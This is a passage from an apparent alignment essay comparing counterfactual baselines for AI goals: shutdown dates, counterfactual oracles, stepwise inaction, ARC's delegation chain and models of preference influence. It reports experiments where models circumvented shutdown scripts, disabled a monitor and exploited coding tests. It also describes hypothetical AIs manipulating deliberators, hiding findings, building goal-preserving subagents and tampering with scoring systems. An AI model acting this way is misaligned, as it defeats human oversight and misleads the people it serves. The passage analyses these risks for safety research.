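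People might still want to move T if they caught the AI manipulating them. With a hypothetical shutdown, they could move it into the past. If they discovered in year eight that the manipulation had begun in year five, they could set T to year four, and the manipulation would not affect the verdict. This would deter manipulation that the AI expected people to detect, but it would also give the AI a reason to hide what it was doing and to win over whoever could change the date. Designers could instead draw T at random and keep it secret. The AI would then be unable to time its manipulation for just before T, but it could still manipulate people slowly from its first day.

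A real shutdown also requires the AI to stop when people tell it to. Thorstad reviews an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the models were told to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting entirely when the instructions explained how to shut down.

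Thorstad concludes that such results are weak evidence that AIs would resist shutdown when a catastrophe is at stake. That seems fair, and newer models may behave differently. A hypothetical shutdown avoids the problem of resistance, because the AI is off in the baseline world by definition.

### How people would react to the switch-off

People who lose an AI they have relied on for ten years may not deliberate calmly. The LessWrong post *corrigibility through stratified indifference* considers a similar baseline, a world where people try to change an AI's goal and the attempt unexpectedly fails. People in that world might panic or try to shut the AI down. If the AI instead switched off at T without explanation, people would probably look for a fault or suspect an attack. They might spend years arguing about security and how to get the AI back, and their conclusions about the long-term future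 could reflect that fear.

If the shutdown were real, announcing the date would keep it from surprising people. They could train replacements to do the AI's work and prepare for the deliberation, but they might also rush to get the AI's advice on everything important before the shutdown.

An announcement works less well when the shutdown is hypothetical. The real world and the baseline world are the same until T, so if people know that the AI will keep running, their counterparts in the baseline world expect this too, and the shutdown surprises them. As with the two gates in *Humans get different counterfactuals*, designers could announce a real 1% chance that the AI will be switched off at T and stay off.

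Rehearsing the shutdown might also help. If operators switched the AI off for a month every year, people would get used to its absence, and researchers could measure how far opinion moved back while it was off. That would give them a rough estimate of f over a month, but the estimate may not hold over a century.

### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, put the shutdown before the influence instead of after it. Someone asks an oracle to predict a quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months. Normally, the oracle gives its answer o, receives a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then does anyone read the answer. Occasionally, an *erasure event* E occurs. Nobody ever sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the true value of F and scores the prediction. The reward is

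$$R = I_E\, S(F, o),$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 otherwise. S is a scoring rule, such as $-(F - o)^2$, that gives the best expected score for an honest estimate. The oracle therefore reports what it expects F to be if nobody reads its answer. It gains nothing by tricking its readers, because whenever it has readers its reward is zero.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a prediction was erased before anyone saw it, the company made a fixed profit between 0 and 25. If people saw the prediction, the company made 70% of that profit plus 60% of the predicted figure. For example, a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if people saw a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero on erased predictions but not on the ones people read, because a perfect forecast of the fixed profit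 is too low by 30% of that profit once people read it. With these numbers, the average squared error on read predictions levels off at about 19.

F could be the verdict of a value-defining deliberation, though Armstrong and O'Rourke do not discuss such deliberations. The oracle would then be scored only when people had deliberated without seeing its prediction. This scoring rule provides most of the protection, and the shutdown alone would add little. An AI that pursues $V_T$ has the opposite incentive, because its goal depends on what people conclude after years of contact with it.

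Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, an oracle that can choose only from a list of short, safe answers, must care only about its next answer. Otherwise it could spread a dangerous message over several answers that are each harmless. An AI that pursues $V_T$ cares about the combined effect of everything it does before T, so limiting the length of each answer would not be enough to prevent this.

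Two warnings about oracles also apply to a deliberation. First, an oracle's answer about whether a treatment will work is useful only if people really test the treatment when the answer is erased. Likewise, people would have to hold the deliberation after an erasure, and scoring the oracle once might take a century. Second, people must not put the same question to another oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle could foresee this and predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer. A replacement AI after T would cause the same problem.

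A critic in *problems with counterfactual oracles* objects that the design moves the difficulty to the automatic scoring system. The oracle might tamper with that system so that its output always matched the prediction, and people could not check because they have promised not to look. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world that the oracle uses for planning. People then never have to discard a real answer, but they also get no real erasures to test the oracle's predictions of what they would conclude without it.

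## The agent does nothing from the present step on

With a fixed shutdown date, everything the AI did before that date affects the verdict. The stepwise option resets the shutdown date to the present at every step. The AI pursues $V_t$ with t set to the present, which is what people would conclude if the AI stopped now, given all that has happened so far. At the next step, that history also includes the AI's latest action.

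An impact measure uses this baseline to determine how large a penalty each action carries. In a value-defining deliberation, the baseline supplies the AI's goal, so the goal may change when the baseline world does.

### What the moving cut time keeps

The best argument for this option is that $V_t$ takes into account what people learn by watching the AI, while an AI that pursues $V_0$ ignores those lessons, even if they show that it was behaving badly. Under $V_t$, if people see the AI doing harm and revise their views, they would carry those revised views into a world where the AI stopped. The deliberators also keep all the science and experience they have gained since launch.

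The baseline world also shares its whole past with the real one, however long the AI has been running. Unlike an AI that pursues $V_0$, an AI that pursues $V_t$ can therefore start its forecast from the people it sees. It still has to predict the rest of the deliberation, which may take another century, but its evidence about the starting point stays up to date.

Krakovna, writing as Vika, says the stepwise baseline has a technical advantage because designers can compute it from the previous state alone, whereas initial inaction requires knowing how many steps have passed since the beginning. Forecasting inaction also needs only a partial model of the world, which predicts what happens when the agent does nothing. If an AI has grown out of earlier systems and has no clear first day, the stepwise baseline spares its designers from having to choose one.

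The drawback is that the imagined stop is always abrupt, so Lindner and colleagues' warning about tasks that need continuous control applies here too. Suppose that after thirty years an AI runs the ports and hospitals. $V_t$ is then the verdict of people whose ports and hospitals have just stopped working. As people depend more on the AI, its goal moves towards whatever they would conclude in an emergency.

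In the discussion of Krakovna's post, Alex Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy and using it in place of inaction, so that the baseline reflects what normally happens. For a deliberation, the default policy could be a plain handover, in which the AI spends a year returning its work to people and then stops. The designers would have to write the handover in advance and keep it free of optimisation, and the year's influence would affect the verdict.

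### The charge of time-inconsistency

In the same discussion, Armstrong objected that the stepwise penalty is time-inconsistent, meaning that the agent's present and later selves disagree about what to do. The agent would therefore accept a loss now to restrict its later choices.

Suppose a robot earns 10 points on Monday for watering a field, which requires starting a pump. Unless the robot shuts off the pump on Tuesday, water will flood a cellar, which counts as an impact of 5. Shutting it off lowers its score by 1. On Monday, the robot compares its plans with a world in which it does nothing from Monday morning on and the cellar stays dry. Starting the pump and later shutting it off scores 10 − 1 = 9, and leaving it on scores 10 − 5 = 5.

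On Tuesday, the robot compares its plans with a world in which it stops on Tuesday morning. The cellar floods in that world too, so the robot loses nothing by leaving the pump on and still loses 1 by shutting it off. It leaves the pump on. If it foresaw this on Monday, it would expect 5 instead of 9, and would sacrifice up to 4 for a device that forced it to shut off the pump.

Whether a real impact measure has this flaw depends on how the agent adds up its penalties. In the usual design, each action carries its own penalty and the agent maximises the total. With inaction rollouts, the robot incurs the penalty of 5 as soon as it starts the pump, whatever it does on Tuesday. Leaving the pump on then scores 10 − 5 = 5, and shutting it off scores 10 − 5 − 1 = 4, so the robot plans on Monday to leave the pump running, and on Tuesday it does. The plan is bad but consistent over time, because a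 penalty that depends only on the latest state and action works like an ordinary reward. Armstrong's post on the subject is now titled *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*, so he seems to have shifted his criticism to the other two baselines.

The charge does apply to verdicts. An AI that pursues $V_t$ may rank its entire future by one verdict on Monday and by a different one on Tuesday, and no single total covers both rankings.

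Suppose that if the AI stopped on Monday, people would conclude that wild places matter most. The AI could free a lot of land by giving everyone cheap synthetic food. By Monday's verdict, this would be worth 10 if the AI kept the same goal. But once people were used to abundance, they would conclude that economic growth matters most. The AI would pursue growth from Tuesday on, and the wilderness that survived would be worth only 2 by Monday's verdict. A slower programme of buying and restoring land would leave people's views unchanged and be worth 9.

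An AI that looks ahead chooses the slow programme, giving up one point to keep its goal. Without the slow programme, it would give up as many as 8 points for a mechanism that held it to Monday's verdict while it distributed the food.

### Agents that expect a new goal

The nearest published design to this one is what Everitt and colleagues call current-RF optimization, where RF stands for reward function. They trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite their own code. At step k, the agent judges all future states by the reward function it has now. It maximises

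$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\, \Theta_k) \quad\text{instead of}\quad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\, \Theta_t),$$

where $\Theta_t$ is the reward function in force at time t. Replacing $\Theta_k$ with $V_k$ gives the stepwise option. The agent gains nothing by making its later goal easy, because only the present goal counts and that is already settled. An AI that pursues the verdict at a fixed future date has no such protection.

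The agent still has to predict how it will act once its goal has changed. *TI-considering* (time-inconsistency-considering) agents take the coming change into account, while *TI-ignoring* agents plan as if they would keep their present goal forever.

An agent that takes into account a future change to its goal has a reason to prevent it, as the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008, because a future self with a different goal will serve the present goal badly. In Everitt and colleagues' gridworld of rocks and diamonds, the TI-considering agent avoids the user, who would correct its goal, and keeps collecting rocks. The TI-ignoring agent doesn't avoid the user or tamper with the settings, and ends up collecting diamonds as intended.

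In the wilderness example, the first kind of agent chooses the slow programme. The second kind distributes the food, expecting to score 10, and switches to growth on Tuesday without resistance.

The first kind has an advantage in deliberations that it lacks in the gridworld. If the AI takes the null action at time t, then $V_{t+1} = V_t$, because both describe the same history. People's own changes of mind are already part of $V_t$, so the AI doesn't need to suppress them. Apart from chance, only the AI's own actions can change its goal, so an AI that wants to keep its goal has a reason not to influence the verdict.

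That can lead to bad conduct, even though it sounds like what designers want. Suppose the AI discovers that fish feel pain much more intensely than anyone thought, and that publishing this would change what people conclude. The AI can then preserve its goal by keeping the discovery secret. Or suppose its medical work makes people less concerned about health. The AI could bring opinion back with a publicity campaign, which is offsetting applied to people's minds. The campaign repairs a side effect if judged by Monday's verdict, but the people it targets would probably call it propaganda.

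Chance gives the AI another reason to interfere with the debate. If the debate could go either way, $V_t$ is a mixture of possible verdicts, and events will gradually favour one of them. If the AI regards the outcome as evidence about a fact that was already settled, it has no objection to learning it. But if its world model contains a separate coin toss for each course of action, like one of the models in the chess example, then the outcome after it acts gives it no information about the verdict it is pursuing now. It would expect its later self to replace the mixture with a single verdict, and might stall the debate to prevent that.

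### Agents that ignore the change

The second kind of agent avoids these incentives, but Everitt and colleagues' result again assumes a private reward function, and human opinions are not private. An AI that wants to protect wild places may try to persuade voters to support a conservation law, without considering its own future goal. If the voters' new views last, they become part of the next baseline.

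Such an agent also does nothing to protect its goal from accidents. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two kinds of agent depends on whether that protection matters more than the user's freedom to change the goal. The training method may determine by default which kind results. The researchers cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning tends to produce agents that ignore changes to their goal, while some versions of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, tend to produce agents that consider them.

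Ignoring the change can harm a person, as an example from Carroll and colleagues shows. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that replans at every step using his current goal encourages him to become one. When he does, he hates it, and the assistant stops encouraging him because it now follows his new preference. It never resists his change of mind, but it has led him into a life he rejects. An assistant that kept his original goal would do worse, because it would keep pushing him to write.

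Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, offers a way to get similar behaviour from an agent that knows its goal may change. The agent first receives a free option to refuse any update to its goal. With that option available, no rational agent would pay to prevent an update by other means. The designers then give it a new goal: for each action, it receives the value that the action would have under the old goal if it refused updates, plus a small bonus δ for accepting them:

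$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q_G(s, a_0) + \delta\, I(i = 1).$$

Here $Q_G$ is the expected value under the old goal G, $a_0$ is the action combined with refusal, and i = 1 means the agent accepts updates. The agent receives this reward when it selects an action, and it doesn't plan beyond that point. Hudson proves that the agent accepts updates and does as well as the original agent until an update arrives.

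In one test, three language models received coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. The researchers warned them that a monitor would shut them down if it detected that they intended to do this. When the models' goal was just to pass and they knew how to disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. With the transformed goal in the prompt, the rate fell to 1%. They still exploited the tests about 92% of the time, so the method made the models accept oversight but did not improve their aims.

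Hudson's guarantee covers only updates that arrive through designated channels. In one of the gridworlds, the ideal agent accepts a shutdown signal from the designated source and disables an undesignated one. A shutdown button is an obvious channel to designate, but a deliberation has no equivalent, because almost anything people hear can change their verdict. The designers would have to specify which ways of changing people's minds the AI must accept. To do that, they would have to distinguish teaching from manipulation, which they hoped a baseline would let them avoid.

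### How small shifts accumulate

An AI can change its goal a great deal without wanting to, because each step's effect on people's opinions becomes part of the next step's starting point. Comparing $V_{t+1}$ with $V_t$ shows only the latest shift, and the stepwise definition never refers back to the opinions people started with.

As with a fixed shutdown date, daily shifts of a hundredth of a percentage point can add up to 36.5 points in ten years if they all go in the same direction. If the directions are random and independent, the typical total is about $0.01 \times \sqrt{3650} \approx 0.6$ points. Random side effects are therefore a minor worry compared with a consistent habit. For example, an AI that always explains moral questions by adding up harms and benefits could teach a whole society to think that way without ever choosing to.

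Recent work on chatbots gives some reason to expect drift in a particular direction. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) criticises personalised assistants for taking a user's currently inferred preferences as their target, and cites earlier research in which feedback loops amplified people's initial preferences. In an example from *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), a user refuses a suggestion to rest but keeps talking, and the model takes this as a preference to finish a report first. The paper argues that some drift, which it calls structural drift, remains even in a simplified model that leaves out emotion, ambiguous goals and social needs as far as possible.

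*Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* (2026) describes how such changes might spread. Someone who starts by exploring arguments with a chatbot may end up repeating its political claims in public without checking them, influencing people who never use AI. A deliberation among people who avoid the AI would therefore still be subject to its influence.

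These papers are mostly about what people think and do while they are using AI. $V_t$ depends on what they would conclude after the AI had stopped, so only lasting effects accumulate. In Carroll and colleagues' example, Bob has been converted to conspiracy theories. An assistant that served his present preferences would keep giving him those theories. An AI that pursued $V_t$ would follow his original views throughout, because he returns to them once the influence stops. Drift in conversation is probably larger than drift in verdicts, though nobody has measured drift in verdicts.

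Building a subagent can have the same effect as gradual drift, but openly. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, a post by Armstrong, argues that subagents completely undermine every impact measure under the stepwise baseline. Once the agent has built a subagent, the subagent keeps working even if the agent takes a null action, so its actions count as part of the baseline. Under initial inaction, the baseline world contains no subagent, and for a large class of measures building one makes no difference.

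In a deliberation, an AI could build a helper that permanently pursues Monday's verdict. On Tuesday the AI would accept its new goal, but the helper would keep lobbying for the old one, and $V_t$ would incorporate the effects. Hudson's extended method penalises creating agents that would not accept correction, but it assumes that the designers know which actions create them.

### Resetting the baseline at set points

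Krakovna's hybrid for impact measures restarts the baseline whenever the agent receives one of its rare rewards. A deliberation could similarly keep its cut time fixed for, say, ten years and then move it to the present. The AI would have one goal for each decade, so its earlier and later selves could disagree only across a reset. Over a century, it would face ten possible changes of goal instead of more than 36,000.

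This leaves the total drift unchanged, but the 36.5 points arrive in one jump at the end of the decade instead of in daily steps of a hundredth of a point. A large jump is easier to notice, and before adopting the new verdict, people could compare forecasts of the old and new ones and ask what had caused the difference. But Carroll and colleagues warn that relearning someone's preferences from time to time may not undo earlier influence, since a person whom the AI has already won over may ask for more of the same. The same could be true of the reviewers at each reset, who would be members of the society that the AI had influenced.

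Krakovna's resets follow a reward, and the natural counterpart here would be to trigger a reset at a milestone, such as a public vote on an interim conclusion. An AI that plans for the change of goal would then have a reason to delay the vote. A fixed date is harder to obstruct, but it might force a reset in the middle of a war or a panic.

Another way to limit planned influence is to shorten the AI's planning horizon. *MONA* (2025) trains an agent to look only one step ahead, with a reward that includes an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent earns no extra approval for a long scheme that the overseer does not understand, so it has no reason to learn one. This should discourage secret campaigns, but it would do less about unplanned drift, since the overseer's judgement may be drifting along with everyone else's.

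### Limiting the total

Designers could instead cap the sum of all the shifts. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) includes bounded influence among its principles. It measures how far people's preferences have moved from where they would be under a reference policy, and limits the total over the whole period. The reference policy need not be inaction, and for an educational system the paper suggests comparing the system with a human tutor.

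Adding up the distance over time is a poor fit for a verdict, however. A shift of 50 points that lasts two years uses as much of the allowance as a shift of one point that lasts a century. The temporary shift may vanish before people finish deliberating, while the small one reaches the verdict. It would be better to limit the distance between the verdicts themselves,

$$d(V_0, V_t) \le B,$$

with the same measure of distance d as for a fixed shutdown date. With B at five percentage points, a steady drift of a hundredth of a point a day would use up the allowance in 500 days. After that, the AI could act only in ways that left the verdict where it was or moved it back, perhaps by campaigning against views it had helped to spread. Carroll and colleagues tested a stricter rule that allows no departure from the way people's preferences would have developed without the AI. In most of their examples,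 the only acceptable policy was to do nothing.

Honest teaching also counts as drift under a cap. If the news about fish would change the verdict by 20 points and the limit is five points, the AI could not publish it, even though hearing such news is one of the main benefits of keeping the deliberators up to date.

The cap also makes $V_0$ necessary again, because calculating how much of the allowance remains requires an estimate of what people would have concluded if the AI had never acted. With the stepwise baseline, designers could stop tracking that increasingly remote world. They could instead measure from the last reset, but a limit of five points per decade still allows 50 points in a century.

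## Using people's initial or actual judgements instead

All the options so far take the verdict from a world in which the AI never acts or has stopped acting. Some researchers would instead use the judgements of people who live with the AI, or those people held when the AI started. They then need another way to limit the AI's influence. Christiano's 2012 formalization put the deliberators in a separate mathematical world, but he later moved toward this approach.

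### Christiano's reasons for a new version

The newer version appears in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded. The computer scientist Wei Dai asked him online what had been wrong with the old one. Christiano's main concern, which Dai had raised years earlier, was that an AI might be able to gain power but unable to reason about such an abstract definition. A lesser concern was that the deliberators would live very differently from anyone in the real world, and so might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours.

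The new version only needs predictions about people who live in the real world while their AI defends them. Ideally, Christiano would make these people indistinguishable from real people, so that nobody could tell from their surroundings that they are one of the imagined people who define the utility function. Most baseline worlds fail this test. For example, someone who sees a much-publicised AI do nothing for ten years could guess that their world exists only to define the real AI's goal.

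Christiano also wanted a definition that uses only questions an AI could realistically learn to answer. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting an AI to report honestly what it knows when people cannot check. In ARC's standard example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and people want to know whether the diamond is really there or someone has tampered with the camera. ARC focuses on a narrow form of the problem, in which people ask clear questions about things they already understand.

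### The chain of delegation

The LessWrong discussion *How is ARC planning to use ELK* quotes the procedure. It begins with a person today, $H_0$, who cannot judge the distant future but can judge the next 24 hours. $H_0$ asks the AI what would happen to them in that time under each plan the AI is considering, and uses the answers to choose a delegate, $H_1$. The delegate will usually be $H_0$ a day later, but could be someone else if $H_0$ is about to die or thinks another person would decide more wisely. $H_1$ chooses $H_2$ in the same way, and so on. After many steps, the delegates understand enough to judge the long-term future, and their judgement defines the utility function for the AI today.

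The AI has to keep people safe, gain influence that it can use flexibly, and use that influence for them once they know what they want. It can do this without predicting these judgements in detail. It does need to make long-range forecasts about influence, but so would a hostile AI that sought power, so ARC hopes that an equally capable AI working for people could make such forecasts too.

Small errors could build up along the chain, as they could in Leake's series of queries. ARC accepts this risk because everyone already takes it by leaving tomorrow's decisions to the person they will be tomorrow. This answer is reasonable for ordinary, gradual change, but less so if a powerful AI arranges what happens in between.

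Most of the people in the chain are imaginary too, since the AI compares many possible futures and only one will happen. But unlike the people in a baseline world, they live with an active AI, and the AI could make any of them real by choosing the plan that leads to their future.

The chain also depends on honest answers. Friedl (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proves that training only on feedback about an agent's behaviour cannot guarantee an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect. The agent may learn to give whatever answers people would judge to be true. The proof does not rule out methods that also examine a model's internal workings, as several of ARC's proposals do, or methods that succeed with high probability but not certainty.

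### The paperclip advertisement

Even honest answers might not reveal subtle manipulation. *Eliciting latent knowledge* gives the example of a ten-second advertisement made by a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible. Five years after watching it, a viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their time to making them. The viewer can review their own reasoning and find nothing wrong.

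ARC's solution is to compare this viewer with versions of the same person who watched other advertisements. Beforehand, the person had no strong preference about which advertisement to watch. If they had watched a different one, they would almost certainly have thought that a future full of paperclips was bad. The AI should therefore follow the typical conclusion across all the worlds that looked equally good in advance. This doesn't require anyone to understand the manipulation or even detect it.

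This method uses counterfactuals, but it gives no special status to the world where the AI does nothing. ARC says it does not trust a situation just because it is the default, since other sophisticated AIs may be manipulating people there. In a baseline world where a competitor's AI fills the gap, that AI may be the one manipulating people.

However, the typical conclusion is sometimes wrong. Suppose people slowly go mad in most possible atmospheres and stay sane only in something close to ordinary air. If the AI averaged over all atmospheres, it would treat madness as the proper result of deliberation. ARC would therefore let good arguments, such as that people reason best in conditions like those they are adapted to, override the average. Somebody then has to judge which conditions matter, much as designers have to choose a baseline world.

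The method also requires the AI to work out what other agents might have done differently, and ARC is unsure whether an AI could do this. ARC calls the idea its best current guess.

### People who favour the future they live in

ARC separates the people who evaluate a possible future from the people who live in it, so the AI can't improve a plan's score by making the inhabitants easy to please.

Dai asked how this would work at the far end of the chain, where a delegate will be busy with their own life and have no opinion about what someone in the past should do. The AI could copy the delegate into a virtual environment and explain the situation, but the copy would then know that it was not in the real world, which Christiano had wanted to avoid. Dai also doubted that the AI could predict people in unlikely and unfamiliar futures. Christiano replied that the delegates should closely resemble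 the people who will really exist, partly because very alien people would be hard to predict.

Christiano would ideally ask each delegate only what they want for their own future. If the AI finds that it could not provide this, perhaps because it had gathered too few resources earlier, it considers a different plan. The delegates never learn that their answers might lead the AI to reject the plan that would make their world real.

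Christiano conceded that the strong form of this idea probably fails. People may become wiser and realise that something in their past went badly. If they admit it, the AI may choose a plan under which they never exist, so they have a reason to claim they are satisfied. They might also look for signs that a possible future is their own and prefer it for that reason. The AI would then have little reason to avoid early mistakes, because the people living with the results would approve anyway. Christiano saw no way to restore that incentive without giving up the separation that protects people from manipulation.

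He thought that many other ways of defining values had a worse form of this problem. A baseline world largely avoids it because the AI does not decide whether that world happens, so its inhabitants cannot save themselves by giving a favourable answer.

### A model of changing preferences

Carroll and colleagues provide a more formal way to compare people's initial, actual and counterfactual judgements. Their model adds a person's cognitive state θ to an ordinary decision problem. This state includes anything that affects how the person evaluates the AI's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Each state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the AI's action $a_t$ can change both the outside world s and the person:

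$$(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}) \sim \mathcal{T}(\cdot \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

To define influence, they compare the AI's policy π with an inaction policy $\pi_{noop}$, which always takes the null action. Let $\xi^\theta$ be the sequence of states the person passes through. The *natural reward evolution* is the probability distribution of this sequence under inaction, and a policy influences the person if

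$$P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \ne P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{noop}).$$

An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy for it influences the person. The reference point for influence is the initial inaction baseline, applied to people's minds. So even a theory of actual preferences uses a world without the AI's influence to define influence.

In the conspiracy example, Bob's ratings rise from −100 to +100 once he is converted. For an AI that maximises his ratings as he gives them, the total from converting him is zero after two steps and positive from the third step on.

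Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person can change only once and never change back. If the long-run average rating is higher after the change than under any policy that avoids it, then every optimal policy causes the change, provided the AI plans far enough ahead. For example, a campaign that first lowers the total rating by 1,000 points and then raises the daily rating by one point makes up the loss in under three years, so an AI that plans for a century would run it.

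A shorter planning horizon removes some of these incentives but creates others. Clickbait gets a good rating at first but makes people distrust later recommendations, so a system that plans only one step ahead has the strongest incentive to recommend it.

### Lock-in to initial preferences

An AI could instead judge everything by the preferences people had at the start, which is equivalent to using a starting-state baseline. It then cannot improve its score by giving people easier goals, but it may have a reason to stop them from changing. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the AI learns his preferences, it keeps showing him conspiracy content. If he lost interest, it would win him back, against his new wishes.

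Carroll and colleagues also describe a cooking game in which a robot helps a player who at first enjoys only delivering finished soups. The player comes to enjoy whatever they do, so once they put a single onion in a pot, they care equally about onions and soups. A robot that serves the initial preference would physically block the player from putting the onion in, even when adding it would raise the team's score.

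*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* models lock-in across a society. A person's values V move towards the values E that suit current conditions, at a learning rate w. Their assistant also pulls them with strength α towards M, its picture of their values, which it updates at rate λ. If conditions change at a steady speed v, people's values eventually trail behind by

$$\frac{\alpha + \lambda}{\lambda w}\,|v|.$$

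With the paper's default settings (α = λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05), the lag equals 40 steps of change, compared with 20 without the assistant's influence. As λ approaches zero, the assistant hardly updates its picture of the person, and the lag grows without limit. In one simulation of a sudden, extreme change in conditions, people whose assistants had little influence on them recovered quickly, while those whose assistants had a strong influence remained badly adapted and kept using the assistants.

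The model assumes that some set of values suits the conditions best and that falling behind those values is a loss. This makes sense for customs that help people coordinate, but we know of no similar target for a moral deliberation. A society might be right to resist what its circumstances reward. Still, the model shows that an AI can slow changes in people's values by reflecting their old views, even if it isn't trying to persuade them.

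### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose judgement they use to score each step. In the table, Bob starts with his original views, and Derek with his ambition to be a poet. The last column is for a recommender that plans at most two steps ahead for a user who still trusts it.

| Objective | Judgement that scores each step | Bob | Derek | News or clickbait |
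|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at that step | Converts him | Leaves him alone | News, then clickbait at the last step |
| Final | The person's at the end | Converts him | Encourages him until the last step | News |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Clickbait |
| Natural shifts | What the person's would have been at that step under inaction | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Clickbait |
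| Constrained real-time | The person's at that step, with all influence forbidden | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |
| Myopic | The person's at that step, ignoring later steps | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Clickbait |
| Privileged | One chosen by the designers | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every possible one, none of which may do worse than under inaction | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |

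The final-reward objective gives the AI the most freedom to manipulate people, because it ignores what they thought earlier. Even with a single step, it would lead the AI to convert Bob. Carroll and colleagues think this resembles the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings, where people compare answers after reading them and a model may learn to win them over with flattery.

The natural-shifts objective comes closest to using a baseline world. It scores what really happens by the preferences people would have had under inaction:

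$$\sum_t \sum_\theta P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{noop})\, R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

Another option is to judge the AI's actions by the preferences people would have if it did nothing. This allows preferences to change, which avoids the worst lock-in, and it protects Bob. It fails Derek because he would keep his ambition to be a poet if the AI did nothing. The AI therefore makes him a poet and continues to encourage him, although he now rates each step at −10. The approach also fails in the clickbait case, because if the AI did nothing, the user would never become disillusioned with the recommender, and a user who still trusts it likes clickbait.

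$V_0$, the verdict from a world of null actions, differs from this objective because it is a single final verdict, not a series of passing preferences. It fits better under the privileged objective, where Carroll and colleagues put Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal to follow what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. They don't object to a privileged judgement if it leads to good behaviour, but they doubt that anyone can identify one. A deliberation might do better for Derek than natural shifts if its participants considered whether to satisfy ambitions that make the people who hold them miserable.

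The two objectives that do well in all three cases use inaction as a constraint. Constrained real-time reward forbids all influence, while ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguous desirability", allows it if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{noop}) \quad \text{for every } \theta,$$

where $EU_\theta$ is the expected total reward as judged from state θ. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that nobody could improve for one state without making it worse for another.

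Both do well here by always choosing inaction, because Carroll and colleagues count ordinary news as the recommender's null action, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. In another example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. ParetoUD allows the AI to make him anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. The researchers were unsure whether this was acceptable.

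An objective based only on mathematical structure can't get every case right, because welcome influence can have the same structure as Bob's conversion. In the paper's example, an AI trainer nudges a tired woman named Diana to exercise. She objects at first but is glad afterwards, and many people would approve of the nudge.

### A baseline that only limits influence

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) also uses a baseline as a limit, but permits some influence. The AI tries to improve people's well-being, and part of the test is whether they would, at the end, endorse what happened. Since an AI could pass that test by changing what people endorse, another rule limits how much it may influence them.

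The rule compares the AI's policy π with a reference policy $\pi^0$. At time t, the divergence is

$$\Delta_\theta(t; \pi, \pi^0) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi^0}[\theta_t]\big),$$

the distance between people's expected preferences under the two policies. A policy is admissible only if

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_\theta(t; \pi, \pi^0) \le B \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta_\theta(t; \pi, \pi^0) \le \delta_{max} \text{ for every } t.$$

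B is the total budget for influence. The paper describes $\delta_{max}$ as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula limits how far people may be from the baseline at any moment. An AI could move people the full $\delta_{max}$ from the baseline in one step and keep them there until the budget ran out. For a deliberation, limiting distance may be more useful than limiting speed, because slow drift could not carry people past the limit.

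The formula compares averages, so it misses some kinds of influence. Suppose a person's opinion would otherwise stay at 0 on a scale from −1 to 1. If the AI pushes it to −1 or 1 with equal probability, the expected opinion is still 0, and the formula counts no influence. Carroll and colleagues compare whole distributions, which would detect this. But neither test would detect the trick from the chess example, which leaves every goal as likely as before. So even a budget of zero would not make the process uninfluenceable.

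The paper leaves open the choice of reference policy $\pi^0$, the distance measure and the size of the limits. It suggests that the right reference policy depends on culture and on a person's stage of development. This choice matters a lot, because any influence the reference policy would also have had doesn't count towards the AI's budget. If the reference policy is a persuasive human tutor, the AI can be just as persuasive without using any of its budget.

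*Constructive Alignment* also warns that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate where people's existing course involves serious harm, such as addiction, discrimination or violence. Helping someone overcome an addiction may require a large change in what they want, which would exceed a strict limit on influence. Designers could relax the limit in such cases, but they would first have to decide which changes are improvements. Most designers would agree about addiction, but they would agree much less about religion or politics, which a long deliberation would also have to consider.

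### The reply in favour of counterfactual worlds

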